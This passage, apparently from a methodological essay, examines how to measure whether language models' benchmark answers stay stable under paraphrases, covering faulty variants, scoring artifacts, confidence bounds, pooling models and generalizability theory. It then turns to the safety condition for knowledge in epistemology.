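| Formal verification | Proves that two formal statements are equivalent | A mismatch between the formal statement and the English sentence |

An overlap filter, such as the 80% limit that Faghih and colleagues set, ensures that the wording differs but not that the question tests the same knowledge. Keeping the change small doesn't ensure this either. In *PertEval* (2024), Li, Hu and colleagues found no relation between the number of characters changed and ratings of whether the question still tested the same knowledge.

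Similarity scores track meaning more closely, but a high score still does not establish that two prompts mean the same thing. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions given to models that grade other models' answers. The average embedding similarity was 0.93, well above the usual threshold of 0.80, but human annotators rated the pairs only 76 out of 100 for equivalence on average. That average could mean that every pair differed slightly in meaning or that a few pairs differed a lot. In the second case, those few pairs would produce false flips.

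Entailment has to hold in both directions because a paraphrase can lose a detail. "Ann bought six red apples" implies "Ann bought six apples", but the reverse is not true. Faghih and colleagues require a score of at least 0.75 in each direction. Their other check on meaning is less independent, since GPT-4.1 mini both wrote the paraphrases and judged them. It was also one of the 13 models tested.

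Human raters need clear criteria. Li, Hu and colleagues use four: the variant must contain the same information, require the same reasoning, have the same answer and be clearly stated. They treat a score of 4 out of 5 as the borderline for an unchanged question. Four groups of people rated ten questions from each of four subjects. The college mathematics paraphrases scored between 3.6 and 3.9, below the researchers' own borderline.

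Formal proof is the most certain way to show that two variants are equivalent, but it covers the fewest variants. Thomas and Thomas supply 18 Lean proofs for representative examples, such as the equivalence of √*x* ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ √*x*. For the other rewordings, they relied on computer algebra, templates, a manual check of a 20% sample of the surface changes, and an expert who read every rewording that used a definition or a different mathematical vocabulary. Even a correct proof may not establish what the English sentence means. Lean's mathematics library defines the square root of a negative number as 0, so "the square root of any real number is at least 0" is true in Lean. A model that rejects the sentence may be following the ordinary convention that negative numbers have no real square root.

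Some faults are easy to catch automatically once someone thinks to look for them. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures whether model graders change their verdicts when their instructions are reworded. The researchers withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark partly because one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every grader look inconsistent. The new version automatically checks that the two instructions in each pair allow the same answers, give "yes" the same meaning, use the vocabulary of the same task, and are not near-copies. The researchers acknowledge that these checks do not prove equivalence, since a model may, for example, apply a different threshold for "accurate" than for "factually correct".

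### One disagreement in thirteen

Five annotators checked about 1,250 of Faghih and colleagues' pairs and agreed with the automatic filter on 92.4% of those from GSM8K. Suppose every disagreement was over a faulty paraphrase and the faults were independent. With an average of 8.4 paraphrases per item, the chance that all of an item's paraphrases are sound would be 0.924^8.4, or about 51%. A model that answered every paraphrase correctly as worded could then have a strict accuracy of only about 51%.

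The last column of the table applies the same calculation to all four benchmarks, using GSM8K's 8.4 paraphrases throughout.

| Benchmark | Pairs checked | Agreement with the filter | Items with at least one faulty paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 380 | 92.4% | 49% |
| MATH-500 | 180 | 94.6% | 37% |
| SimpleQA | 460 | 96.9% | 23% |
| TruthfulQA | 232 | 98.0% | 16% |

These estimates are rough. With only 380 pairs, sampling error alone puts the GSM8K figure anywhere from about 35% to 60%.

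The assumptions are also too pessimistic. The two conflicting strict accuracies for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, 70.0% and 87.2%, are both above 51%, so some disagreements must be harmless or the faults must cluster on a few questions. A paraphrase can change a question's meaning slightly without changing the answer, and annotators also make mistakes. But even if only a quarter of the disagreements changed the answer, about 15% of items would contain a faulty paraphrase. That could account for up to 14 of the 24 points between GPT-4.1's headline accuracy and the lower strict figure.

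When Faghih and colleagues added GPT-5 as a second judge, human agreement on GSM8K rose to about 97.7%. With 7.3 paraphrases per item, the same calculation gives 16% of items with at least one faulty paraphrase. The team then recalculated how often the original label differed from the most frequent label across the paraphrases.

| Model | Mismatch rate, one judge | GPT-5.4 mini must also agree | GPT-5 must also agree |
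|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.66% | 2.18% | 1.35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 2.67% | 1.98% |
| GPT-4o | 2.88% | 2.69% | 2.08% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.70% | 11.56% | 12.77% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 17.70% | 19.15% | 18.78% |

The weaker models' instability barely changes under the stricter filters, so it doesn't come from faulty paraphrases. For the three stronger models, the GPT-5 filter removed between 28% and 49% of the mismatches. Faulty paraphrases probably caused many of the removed mismatches.

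The mismatch rate is also a lenient test of paraphrase quality, because one faulty paraphrase out of eight rarely changes the most frequent label. Faghih and colleagues report that a substantial gap between any-variant and strict accuracy remained under every filter. But the stricter filters also left fewer paraphrases, which narrows the gap regardless of their quality, so the comparison can't show how much of the original gap faulty paraphrases caused.

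### Using models to find faulty variants

Thomas and Thomas propose a check that costs less than $10 and needs no answer key for the paraphrases. If a paraphrase is faulty, most models should fail it even though they pass the original. The check flags a paraphrase when at least six of nine models do this, or at least three when only four models are used.

In their own data, 7 of the 15 connective rewordings they examined, which replace logical words such as "if", were faulty. In one theorem, a number that divides two others also divides their sum. The paraphrase changed this to a number dividing the sum "exactly when" it divides each of the two, which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. The answer key was wrong, so models that correctly answered "false" were marked as failing. Two human annotators confirmed the seven faults after discussing the cases they had first disagreed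 on. Removing the faulty rewordings cut the failure rate on connective rewordings from 22.2% to about 11%.

Other faults arose when a paraphrase dropped context. In the setting of one original theorem, the square of a number's absolute value equals the square of the number. This isn't true for all complex numbers, but the paraphrase said only "a number". Claude rejected it and gave the imaginary unit *i* as a counterexample.

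Thomas and Thomas then applied the audit to MathCheck, which pairs each original problem with a paraphrase. The audit flagged 4 of the 129 groups. The counts below, calculated from their percentages, show how many groups each model answered correctly in both forms.

| Model | All 129 groups | Without the four flagged groups |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 (1st) | 123 (1st) |
| GPT-4o | 122 (2nd) | 119 (4th) |
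| Claude Haiku | 121 (3rd) | 121 (2nd) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 (4th) | 120 (3rd) |

GPT-4o fell from second to fourth because it had answered three of the four flagged groups correctly, while the other models had failed all four. Four faulty items can therefore reorder a published ranking, though this ranking was already uncertain because only one group separated each model from the next.

The larger problem is that the audit cannot distinguish a faulty variant from a valid one that most models get wrong. Thomas and Thomas say that the flagged items inflated GPT-4o's score, but some of those paraphrases may have been valid, and GPT-4o may have been the only model to interpret them correctly. In one flagged group, the original gives a time of 0.5 hours a day, the paraphrase gives 30 minutes, and all four models failed to convert the units. Unless the paraphrase also lost other information, this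 is a real model error, which a robustness test should detect.

The audit also misses faulty variants when the models' answers match the key. A manual check of 40 MathCheck groups found four suspect paraphrases, none of which the audit had flagged. One was the problem about Alex's weight. Another changed "four times as old as" to "four times more than", which strictly means five times. Such faults cause no false flips if every model answers according to the intended meaning, but they penalise a model that follows the literal wording.

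An audit of this kind leaves few variants that most of the models get wrong, whether or not those variants were valid. The flip rates on the cleaned set may therefore understate any weakness that the models share. Li and colleagues' *PertEval* has a similar circularity. One of its tests changes questions that all the models answered correctly and accepts the change as valid if GPT-4 Turbo still does equally well. Putting the options before the question lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 11.5 points on world history. The researchers kept that change anyway, because it leaves the content intact, and attributed the drop to the model. That was reasonable, but it relied on their own reading of the questions rather than on the test.

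### Flips that come from the scoring

Even a perfect variant can produce a false flip if the scoring is wrong. An extraction program searches a model's reply for something like "Answer: B" and may treat anything else as an error. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) checked their own software for testing robustness on safety benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, their program could extract an answer from only 44% of Qwen-2.5-7B's replies and marked the other 56% wrong. If a variant leads the model to phrase its replies differently, the program may extract answers from more or fewer of them, and accuracy will appear to change.

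The same team found a bug with the opposite effect. One part of the software changed the labels of the answer options, but the part that scored the model used its own copy of the prompt, which still had the original labels. On two benchmarks, every "variant" the model received was therefore identical to the original question. A model will look perfectly stable in such a test, and the final scores don't reveal the mistake.

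Scoring by log-likelihood avoids extracting an answer from generated text, because the researcher takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. But these probabilities also depend on how familiar the wording is. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* showed this with two small models trained from scratch, one on English text and the other on the same text translated into Spanish and back. The two should have learned roughly the same facts, yet standard scoring put the first model 2.3 points ahead on the ARC-Easy science questions and 4.4 points ahead on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

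The proposed remedy, ParaEval, scores each option by the most probable of up to six phrasings. It reduced the first gap to 0.1 points and turned the second into a 1.3-point lead for the other model. The same explanation is supported by another result, in which an English model led a Spanish one by 5.3 points on ARC-Easy under log-likelihood scoring, but the two scored 33.1% and 33.2% when they wrote out their answers. So if a robustness test rewords the options and scores them by log-likelihood, some of its flips will reflect how common the new words are. ParaEval corrects for this when comparing what models know, but it can't measure stability because it keeps only the most probable phrasing of each option.

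*Flaw or Artifact?* shows how large the distortion can be. It tested seven models with twelve prompt templates, which varied the instructions and answer format but not the question. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when another language model judged written answers instead. With the same change in scoring, the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

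This is convincing evidence that scoring can distort average accuracy. Better scoring removes the large swings in the average, but the paper's own human grading shows that individual answers still switch between right and wrong. People graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, under all twelve templates. The model was always right or always wrong on only 73% of the questions. This share was 88% on SimpleQA but only 52% on GPQA.

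Model graders also make errors. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 of them the same items under two equivalent instructions, and also repeated one instruction unchanged. When deciding whether a statement was factually correct, the graders agreed with themselves about 5.7 percentage points less often when the instruction was reworded than when it was repeated. Faghih and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the grading instructions fixed for every variant. Their requirement that three of four graders agree also helps. But the remaining errors compound across variants, as faulty paraphrases do. If a grader wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers, independently each time, a perfect model will fail about 8% of items with eight variants each.

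### The choice of rewordings affects the ranking

A set of valid variants can still favour one model over another. Thomas and Thomas compared GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two of their eight families of rewordings. Comparison-order rewordings turn "*a* is at least *b*" into "*b* is at most *a*". Definition rewordings replace a term with its meaning, so "prime" becomes "has exactly two positive divisors".

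| Family | Claude Sonnet 4.6 failures | GPT-4o failures |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison order | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Definition | 6.0% | 10.0% |

Suppose a benchmark contains only these two families, and a share *w* of its variants changes the comparison order. Sonnet's failure rate, in percent, is then 16.7*w* + 6(1 − *w*), and GPT-4o's is 10(1 − *w*). The two rates are equal when *w* is about 19%. Sonnet ranks first below that share, and GPT-4o ranks first above it, so the ranking depends on the mix of variants the benchmark's designers choose. None of the nine models in *FormInv* was best on all eight families.

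The evidence for this reversal is thin. The reported percentages and totals imply that the set contained only 12 comparison-order rewordings, so Sonnet's 16.7% is two failures. On the larger set of theorems, its rate fell to 8.3%, or two out of 24. One of its failures was the square-root statement, whose truth depends on Lean's convention. On definitions, the two models differ by only two failures out of 50. Thomas and Thomas advise caution about the smallest families.

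*PertEval* reports a larger reversal. When Li and colleagues paraphrased multiple-choice questions from four MMLU subjects, Llama-3-8B kept 81% of its correct answers and GLM-3-Turbo kept 72%. When they instead asked the models to judge each option separately, Llama-3-8B kept only 40% and GLM-3-Turbo kept 68%. Which model ranks as more stable therefore depends on which of these changes a test uses.

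### Checks for a credible perturbation set

- People who can answer the questions compare a random sample of variants with the originals, and the researchers report the share of items with at least one faulty variant as well as the share of faulty variants.
- Someone works out the answer to each sampled variant without seeing the original answer. Where the subject allows it, computer algebra or a formal proof confirms the result.
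- One model writes the variants and a different one checks them, and neither is among the models under test.
- A person reads any variant that most models fail before anyone removes it, and the researchers report results with and without the removed variants.
- The researchers confirm that the changed text reaches both the model and the scoring program, and report how many replies the program could not read for each kind of variant.
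- People regrade a sample of the apparent flips, including replies that the grader marked correct.
- The results appear separately for each kind of rewording, with the number of variants in each.

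## How many variants does it take to call one answer stable?

Strict accuracy covers only the variants on a fixed list, but a claim that an answer is stable also covers untested variants. That claim needs a different quantity, per-item stability, which is the probability that a model answers a given item correctly on a variant drawn at random from a stated population. The item's failure rate is 1 minus its stability.

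Some sets of variants are small enough to test completely. Four answer options can be ordered in only 24 ways, so if a model with fully repeatable answers passes all 24, its stability under reordering is exactly 100%. Paraphrases have no such limit, so a researcher has to specify which ones count, such as those that GPT-4.1 mini writes from certain hints and that pass certain filters. A stability of 95% measured on those paraphrases does not apply to typos or translations.

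### What an unbroken run of passes rules out

If an item's failure rate is *q*, it has a (1 − *q*)*ᵏ* chance of passing *k* independently drawn variants in a row. This chance is 5% when *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), and smaller for any higher *q*. After *k* passes and no failures, a researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below that value.

| Variants passed without a failure | Failure rates excluded |
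|---|---|
| 4 | Above 53% |
| 8 | Above 31% |
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 20 | Above 14% |
| 59 | Above 5% |
| 299 | Above 1% |

If a model answers all *k* variants of a question correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate for that question is about 3/*k* when *k* is large. With Faghih and colleagues' eight or so paraphrases per question, the limit is about 31%, and with Thakur and colleagues' twenty rewordings, it is 14%. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 variants, which would require 826,000 answers per model for MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions.

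The 95% applies to one item chosen in advance. If 1,000 items all had a failure rate of 26%, about 49 would pass all ten variants, and a researcher who picked out only those would wrongly call them stable.

Requiring a perfect run also rejects many good items. An item with a 2% failure rate has a 70% chance of failing at least one of 59 variants. Allowing one failure requires 93 variants to rule out the same 5% failure rate, but it raises that item's chance of passing from 30% to 44%.

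This method can't practically show very high stability, because showing that a model fails less than once in 100,000 variants would take about 300,000 correct answers in a row. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) generates problems from templates by changing the nouns and numbers. It leaves out combinations of template and model where failures were too rare to estimate within the budget.

### When variants resemble each other

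The bound assumes independent draws. Paraphrases from separate requests to the same writing model are independent even if they look alike, but they represent only the wordings that model tends to produce. If the target population is every way a user might ask the question, paraphrases from one source form a cluster, and a second paraphrase from that cluster adds less information than the first.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent variants a correlated set is equivalent to. If variants come in families of *m*, and results within a family have a correlation of *c*, then *k* variants are equivalent to about *k*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*c*) independent ones. Sixty paraphrases in six families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to about eleven. Sixty passes would then rule out only failure rates above about 24%, compared with 5% if all sixty were independent.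 If the results within each family were always identical, the sixty would be equivalent to six, and the limit would rise to about 39%. These limits are approximate because the formula was designed for averages.

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, measured such clustering in four sets of prompts that attack a model's safeguards, grouping the prompts by embedding similarity. The number of prompts was 1.3 to 5.6 times the number of independent samples. With the same overstatement, 59 passes would exclude failure rates above 6% at best and 25% at worst. These prompts were different attacks, and paraphrases of one question may well be more alike.

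### What the other items can add

Eight answers to one question give little information, but the hundreds of other questions in a benchmark show how stable the language model's answers usually are. A beta-binomial model combines the two sources. It assumes that each question has its own stability and that these stabilities follow a beta distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, *a* and *b*. The mean stability is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the smaller *a* + *b* is, the more questions have a stability near 0 or 1.

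The researcher estimates *a* and *b* from the whole benchmark. If the model answers *r* of an item's *k* variants correctly, the updated distribution for that item, called the posterior, is a beta distribution with parameters *a* + *r* and *b* + *k* − *r*. Its mean is (*a* + *r*)/(*a* + *b* + *k*).

For example, GPT-4.1's mean accuracy over paraphrases of GSM8K questions was 89.7%, and the lower of its two published strict accuracies was 70.0%, with about eight paraphrases per question. A beta distribution with *a* = 1.44 and *b* = 0.16 approximately reproduces both figures. If the model answers all eight paraphrases of a question correctly, the posterior has parameters 9.44 and 0.16, so the estimated stability is 9.44/9.6, or 98%.

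| Right answers | Estimated stability | 95% lower limit, with pooling | 95% lower limit, from this item alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 98% | 91% | 69% |
| 7 of 8 | 88% | 68% | 53% |

Pooling helps a great deal, but the label for an individual item is still uncertain. An item with seven right answers could easily have a stability of 70% or 98%. Under the same statistical model, the average over all 989 questions is precise to within about 1.3 percentage points, because the errors on individual items largely cancel. A benchmark can therefore measure a language model's average stability precisely without identifying which answers are stable.

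The pooled limits assume that the beta distribution has the right shape, which two summary figures are not enough to test, and that the item is typical of the benchmark. If most of the other questions are easy, an unusually obscure one will look more stable than it is. Faulty paraphrases also count as instability.

Llewellyn and colleagues relax the second assumption by pooling only within groups of similar prompts. They assign one success rate to all prompts in a group and weight every group equally in the overall score. This reduced the error in predicting held-out results by between 4% and 73%. It also changed some average success rates. On one set of attacks, the estimate fell from 31% to about 25% because large groups of similar prompts no longer dominated.

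Adding items does not always make an average more trustworthy, because if every item uses the same instruction, the effect of that instruction does not shrink. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, demonstrated this with language models that judged pairs of chatbot replies. With one judge and one prompt, the usual 95% confidence interval at 2,000 comparisons contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around the result for that one judge and prompt.

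### Separating the wording from chance

When a model samples its answers randomly, a researcher needs several answers to each of several variants to separate the effect of wording from chance. Repeating only the original question is not enough. Zhu (2026) points out in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that agreement across samples at one prompt measures only the noise from decoding.

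Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, used this design to study how models act in moral dilemmas. They gave each model five paraphrases of a scenario and sampled 100 decisions for each. The dilemmas have no right answer, but the calculation is the same for correctness. If *p* is the average rate over the paraphrases and *m* is the number of answers per paraphrase, then:

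variance due to wording = observed variance between paraphrases − *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*

The last term is the binomial variance, the variance that chance alone would produce if all paraphrases had the same rate. If the result is negative, it is set to zero.

Suppose a model answers five paraphrases correctly 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the time. The variance of these rates is 0.025. With 100 answers per paraphrase, the binomial variance is 0.8 × 0.2/100 = 0.0016, so nearly all of the variation comes from the wording. With ten answers per paraphrase, the binomial variance is 0.016, almost two-thirds of the total. In Libert and colleagues' test, the rates for two paraphrases of the same scenario differed by up to 99 percentage points. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large, since the standard error of each rate was at most five points.

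Zhang and colleagues put meaningless text before questions. Their instability score uses the absolute size of each change in accuracy, which noise inflates, so they needed a different correction. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, with or without the text, comparing 20 answers given with the text to 20 given without it will show an average absolute change of about 13 points.

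Their noise floor is an estimate of this false change, and they calculate it with a bootstrap, a method that draws repeatedly from existing data:

1. Take the 20 answers that the model gave to a question without any added text.
2. Draw at random from these answers, with repeats allowed, to create one imitation baseline and ten imitation groups that stand for the ten added texts.
3. Calculate the instability score as if the groups were real.
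4. Repeat many times, average the scores, and subtract that average from the observed score.

All the imitation answers come from the same source, so any difference between the groups is due to chance. Zhang and colleagues warn that subtracting this floor does not give an unbiased estimate of the text's effect. The floor is calculated as if nothing changed, but noise adds much less to the absolute size of a large real change than to a change of zero, so subtracting the full floor can understate real instability. To check their measure of the worst losses, they also used one set of answers to find the worst-affected questions and another to measure how much those questions lost. If the same answers were used for both, a question could be among the worst partly through bad luck.

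A significance test can show whether wording matters for a particular item. Thomas and Thomas propose Cochran's Q test for future analyses of individual theorems. The data form a table of right and wrong answers with one column per variant. If *k* is the number of columns, *C* a column's number of right answers, *R* a row's number of right answers and *T* the total, then:

Q = (*k* − 1) × (*k* Σ*C*² − *T*²) / (*k* *T* − Σ*R*²)

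Suppose a model answers four wordings of one question ten times each, with one run per row. It gets 10, 10, 9 and 3 answers right, and the one run that fails on the third wording also fails on the fourth. Q is then 18.5, and the probability of a value this high by chance is about 0.0003. Thomas and Thomas suggest dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of theorems tested. With 103 theorems the threshold is 0.0005, so this result would be significant.

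To detect fragile answers, a researcher has to run the test separately for each item, with repeated answers as the rows. With only one answer per variant, the table has a single row and Q always equals *k* − 1 (unless all the answers are the same, when it is undefined), so the test gives no information about the item. If the rows are different items, the test compares the wordings' total scores, and losses on some items cancel gains on others. For the invented Model F, which gets eight of ten questions right in every wording, Q is zero. McNemar's test, the version for two variants, has the same limitation.

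### Splitting the variation into its sources

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational tests, extends this idea to several sources of variation at once. A researcher first tests every item under every combination of conditions and estimates how much of the variance comes from each source. The researcher then uses these estimates to predict how precise other designs would be.

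Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied the theory to 15 open models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,365 school science questions from ARC-Easy in 32 configurations, which combined four instruction wordings, four option orders, and zero or two solved examples. The table shows how much of the variance in overall accuracy each factor explained for four of the models.

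| Model | Mean accuracy | Range over configurations | Wording | Option order | Number of examples | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 61.0% | 26 points | 19% | 0% | 73% | 8% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 61.3% | 8 points | 71% | 1% | 4% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.2% | 1.1 points | 9% | 46% | 26% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | 52 points | 29% | 0% | 41% | 29% |

The main source of variation differs even between two models of the same size and similar accuracy, so a researcher cannot assume that wording or option order matters most. A source can also explain a large share of the variance but have little effect on accuracy. Option order explains 46% of the variance for Qwen2.5-7B, but the model's accuracy varies by only about one point in total, and the margin of error on that 46% runs from 10% to 75%.

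These shares describe average accuracy. Li and Ni also measured how reliably one configuration shows which items are hard for a model. Reliability here is the share of differences between items that would reappear under other configurations. A single configuration had a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model. Averaging over all 32 configurations gave a reliability of at least 0.85 for every model that scored above chance.

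The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *K* configurations as *Kg*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*g*), where *g* is the reliability of one configuration. At *g* = 0.65, five configurations are enough to reach 0.9. At 0.34, the value for Llama-3.2-3B, it takes 18. Two models that guessed nearly at random had a reliability of 0.04 with one configuration and only about 0.55 even with 32.

Reliability depends on how much items differ from one another as well as on how often answers change, so a reliability of 0.65 does not mean that 35% of answers change. Calculations from Li and Ni's figures show that two random configurations give different results on only about 2.6% of items for Qwen2.5-7B, whose reliability is 0.65, and on about 25% for Qwen2-0.5B, whose reliability is 0.48. The larger model's reliability is not much higher because it gets almost everything right, which leaves few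 real differences between items to detect. Zhu warns of a similar problem with models that grade answers. In a simulation, the same grader with the same error rate had a reliability between 0.01 and 0.68, depending only on how much the graded responses varied in quality. A reliability score should therefore appear alongside the share of items that change.

Li and Ni also argue that some factors should not be averaged. They treat wording and option order as interchangeable, but the number of examples as part of what a result means, since papers report "zero-shot" and "two-shot" accuracy by name. Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without examples and lost by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Much of Llama's loss came from how the examples were laid out. Its two-shot accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when the same two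 examples appeared as earlier turns in a conversation. The 32-configuration reliability is only a rough guide, because it mixes zero-shot and two-shot results.

### Cheaper ways to cover many prompts

The influential 2024 paper *State of What Art?*, by Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, argued for testing models with many prompts. They ran 20 models on 39 tasks with thousands of rewritten instructions, collecting about 6.5 million answers, and found that the models' rankings differed across many of the instructions. Limited resources kept them to 100 examples per instruction.

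Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which tests only a small part of the grid of prompt templates and items and predicts the rest. In its simplest form, each template has a score for how much it helps, and each item has a difficulty. The predicted chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the template's score minus the item's difficulty. A template with a score of 1 and an item with a difficulty of 0.5 give a 62% chance. PromptEval chooses which template-item pairs to test so that every template and every item gets about the same number of tests. On MMLU, it closely estimated how accuracy varied over 100 templates, using only as many tests as it takes to evaluate two templates in full.

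This saving is possible because the method estimates the accuracy of each template, not the stability of each item. Models S and F both score 80% in every wording, so even a perfect PromptEval estimate would be the same for both. PromptEval's simple model also assumes that a helpful template helps on every item. It therefore cannot predict answers that depend on a particular combination of wording and item, as fragile answers often do.

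Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, treat the prompt as a random draw from all rewordings that preserve its meaning, and estimate how many draws a meaningful result needs. For example, if accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points across rewordings, the usual formula for an average gives about 35 rewordings to estimate mean accuracy to within 1 point, and about nine to estimate it to within 2 points. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, later used their approach with up to ten versions of each of 222 questions, or 2,131 prompts per model. That may be enough to estimate an average, but a model that answers all ten versions of a question correctly could still have a failure rate of up to 26% on that question.

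Another way to use fewer variants is to decide during the test when to stop. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a set of guidelines for evaluating software engineering tools, recommends sampling until the estimate reaches a chosen precision or the budget runs out. For individual answers, testing can stop at the first confirmed failure on a valid variant. An item with a 20% failure rate takes five variants on average to fail, so only the more stable items need many variants. Stopping at the first failure biases the raw success rate, but the beta-binomial posterior is still valid.

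### Dividing a fixed budget

The best division of a budget depends on whether the aim is a precise average or a verdict on individual items. For the average, Messing simplifies the choice to a sum of error terms. With *N* items, *V* prompts and *R* repeated answers per combination, the main terms are:

error variance = items/*N* + prompts/*V* + (items × prompts)/(*N* × *V*) + noise/(*N* × *V* × *R*)

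Here each name stands for the variance from that source, and "items × prompts" is the variance from prompts that suit some items better than others. In Messing's MMLU test, differences between items accounted for about 80% of the error and the prompt terms for 2.7%, so the best plan was to add items until they ran out, and then add prompts. At the larger budgets, this plan had about half the error of testing every item with one prompt. Using the budget for three repeats of each item gave a larger error than either.

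Testing more items improves the stability estimate for one item only if data are pooled across items. If the item gets *B* answers spread over *V* variants, the error variance is wording/*V* + noise/*B*. Only new variants reduce the first term, so a fixed number of answers gives the most precise estimate when each variant is answered once. For example, if the variance is 0.04 from wording and 0.12 from noise, twenty variants with one answer each give a standard error of 9 points, while five variants with four answers each give 12. Repeats are still needed to find out why an answer changed, and they may be the better choice if checking each new variant takes a lot of work.

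With a budget of 10,000 answers from one model, a reasonable design has four steps:

1. Define the population of variants before testing and divide it into about eight families, such as changes of vocabulary, sentence structure and option order. Keep the number of solved examples fixed, or run a separate test for each number.
2. Use 2,000 answers for a pilot with 50 items, eight variants per item and five answers per variant. This gives estimates of the noise and of the variance from each family.
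3. Use 4,000 answers to test 500 items on eight variants each, one from every family. Fit the beta-binomial model to these results. If the results resemble GPT-4.1's on GSM8K, mean accuracy will be precise to within about 2 points.
4. Use the remaining 4,000 answers for up to 67 items whose individual stability matters, chosen before the results are known. Test each on up to 59 new variants, and stop at the first failure once a person has confirmed that the variant is valid.

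An item that passes all 59 variants has a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence, if the variants are close to independent draws. Even if all 67 items had a failure rate of exactly 5%, about three would pass, so the published results should state how many items entered the last step. For the other 433 items, the results should give an estimated stability with a margin of error, because eight answers each are too few to label any of them stable.

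## What does the safety condition on knowledge require?

A belief can be true by luck, just as an answer can be correct by luck. In Bertrand Russell's example, someone looks at a clock at noon, not knowing that it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, and concludes that it is noon. The belief is true, and trusting a clock is reasonable. But most people judge that this person doesn't know the time, because a glance five minutes earlier would have led to the same belief, which would then have been false.

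The safety condition explains this verdict. Under this condition, a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* traces the search for such a condition to Edmund Gettier, who showed in 1963 that a belief can be both true and justified without being knowledge. In one of his cases, Jones hears from his boss that Smith will get a promotion, and sees Smith put ten coins in his pocket. Jones infers that the man who gets the promotion has ten coins in his pocket. He is right, but only because he gets the promotion himself and happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. If he had been carrying nine, his belief would have been false.

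Robert Nozick had earlier proposed a different test, called sensitivity: a person knows something only if, were it false, they would not believe it. Comesaña gives a counterexample in *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases*. Someone leaves a glass of iced water outside at noon on a July day in Tucson and a couple of hours later believes that the ice has melted. They would have believed this even if the ice had stayed frozen, so the belief fails Nozick's test. Yet they clearly know that the ice has melted. Their belief meets the safety condition because, in that heat, they could not easily have held it while the ice was still frozen.

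The two tests are not equivalent, even though each is the contrapositive of the other (the same conditional with its two parts swapped and negated). A conditional about what would have happened can be true when its contrapositive is false. Suppose Boris stayed away from a party only to avoid Olga, who would have gone in any case. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. The contrapositive is that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have stayed away too, which is false because he would then have had no reason to avoid the party.

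### The formulations of Sosa, Williamson and Pritchard

Ernest Sosa, in *How to Defeat Opposition to Moore* (1999), calls a person S's belief in a claim p safe if "not easily would S believe that p without it being the case that p". Timothy Williamson writes in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), "If one knows, one could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". Duncan Pritchard, in *Epistemic Luck* (2005), holds that if someone knows that p, their belief is true in "nearly all, if not all" of the nearby possible worlds in which they form it in the same way as in the actual world. Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, quotes all three before arguing that knowledge need not be safe.

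Sosa also states the condition as the conditional "if S were to believe p, p would be true." On the best-known theory of such conditionals, by David Lewis, this is true whenever S believes p and p is true, because Lewis counts the actual world as the closest world to itself. Every true belief would then be safe, including the one based on the stopped clock. Sosa therefore follows Nozick in requiring p to be true throughout a range of close worlds in which S believes it.

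### What makes a world close?

A possible world is a complete way things could have been. A world where the clock stopped at five to twelve is close to the actual world, because little would have had to be different, while a world where nobody ever invented clocks is remote. A belief is unsafe if the person holds it on the same basis in a close world where it is false. Williamson's example is someone who looks at a tree and correctly judges its height to the inch. The tree could easily have been an inch taller and looked the same, so the person doesn't know its height to the inch.

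Worlds in which the person forms no belief don't count against safety. Someone who sees a car coming can know it is coming, even if they could easily have been watching a squirrel instead. Close worlds can also have a different past. Suppose Sally sees red shoes in a showroom lit by red lamps, and the owner could easily have put white shoes there that morning. White shoes would have looked the same, so Sally doesn't know the shoes are red.

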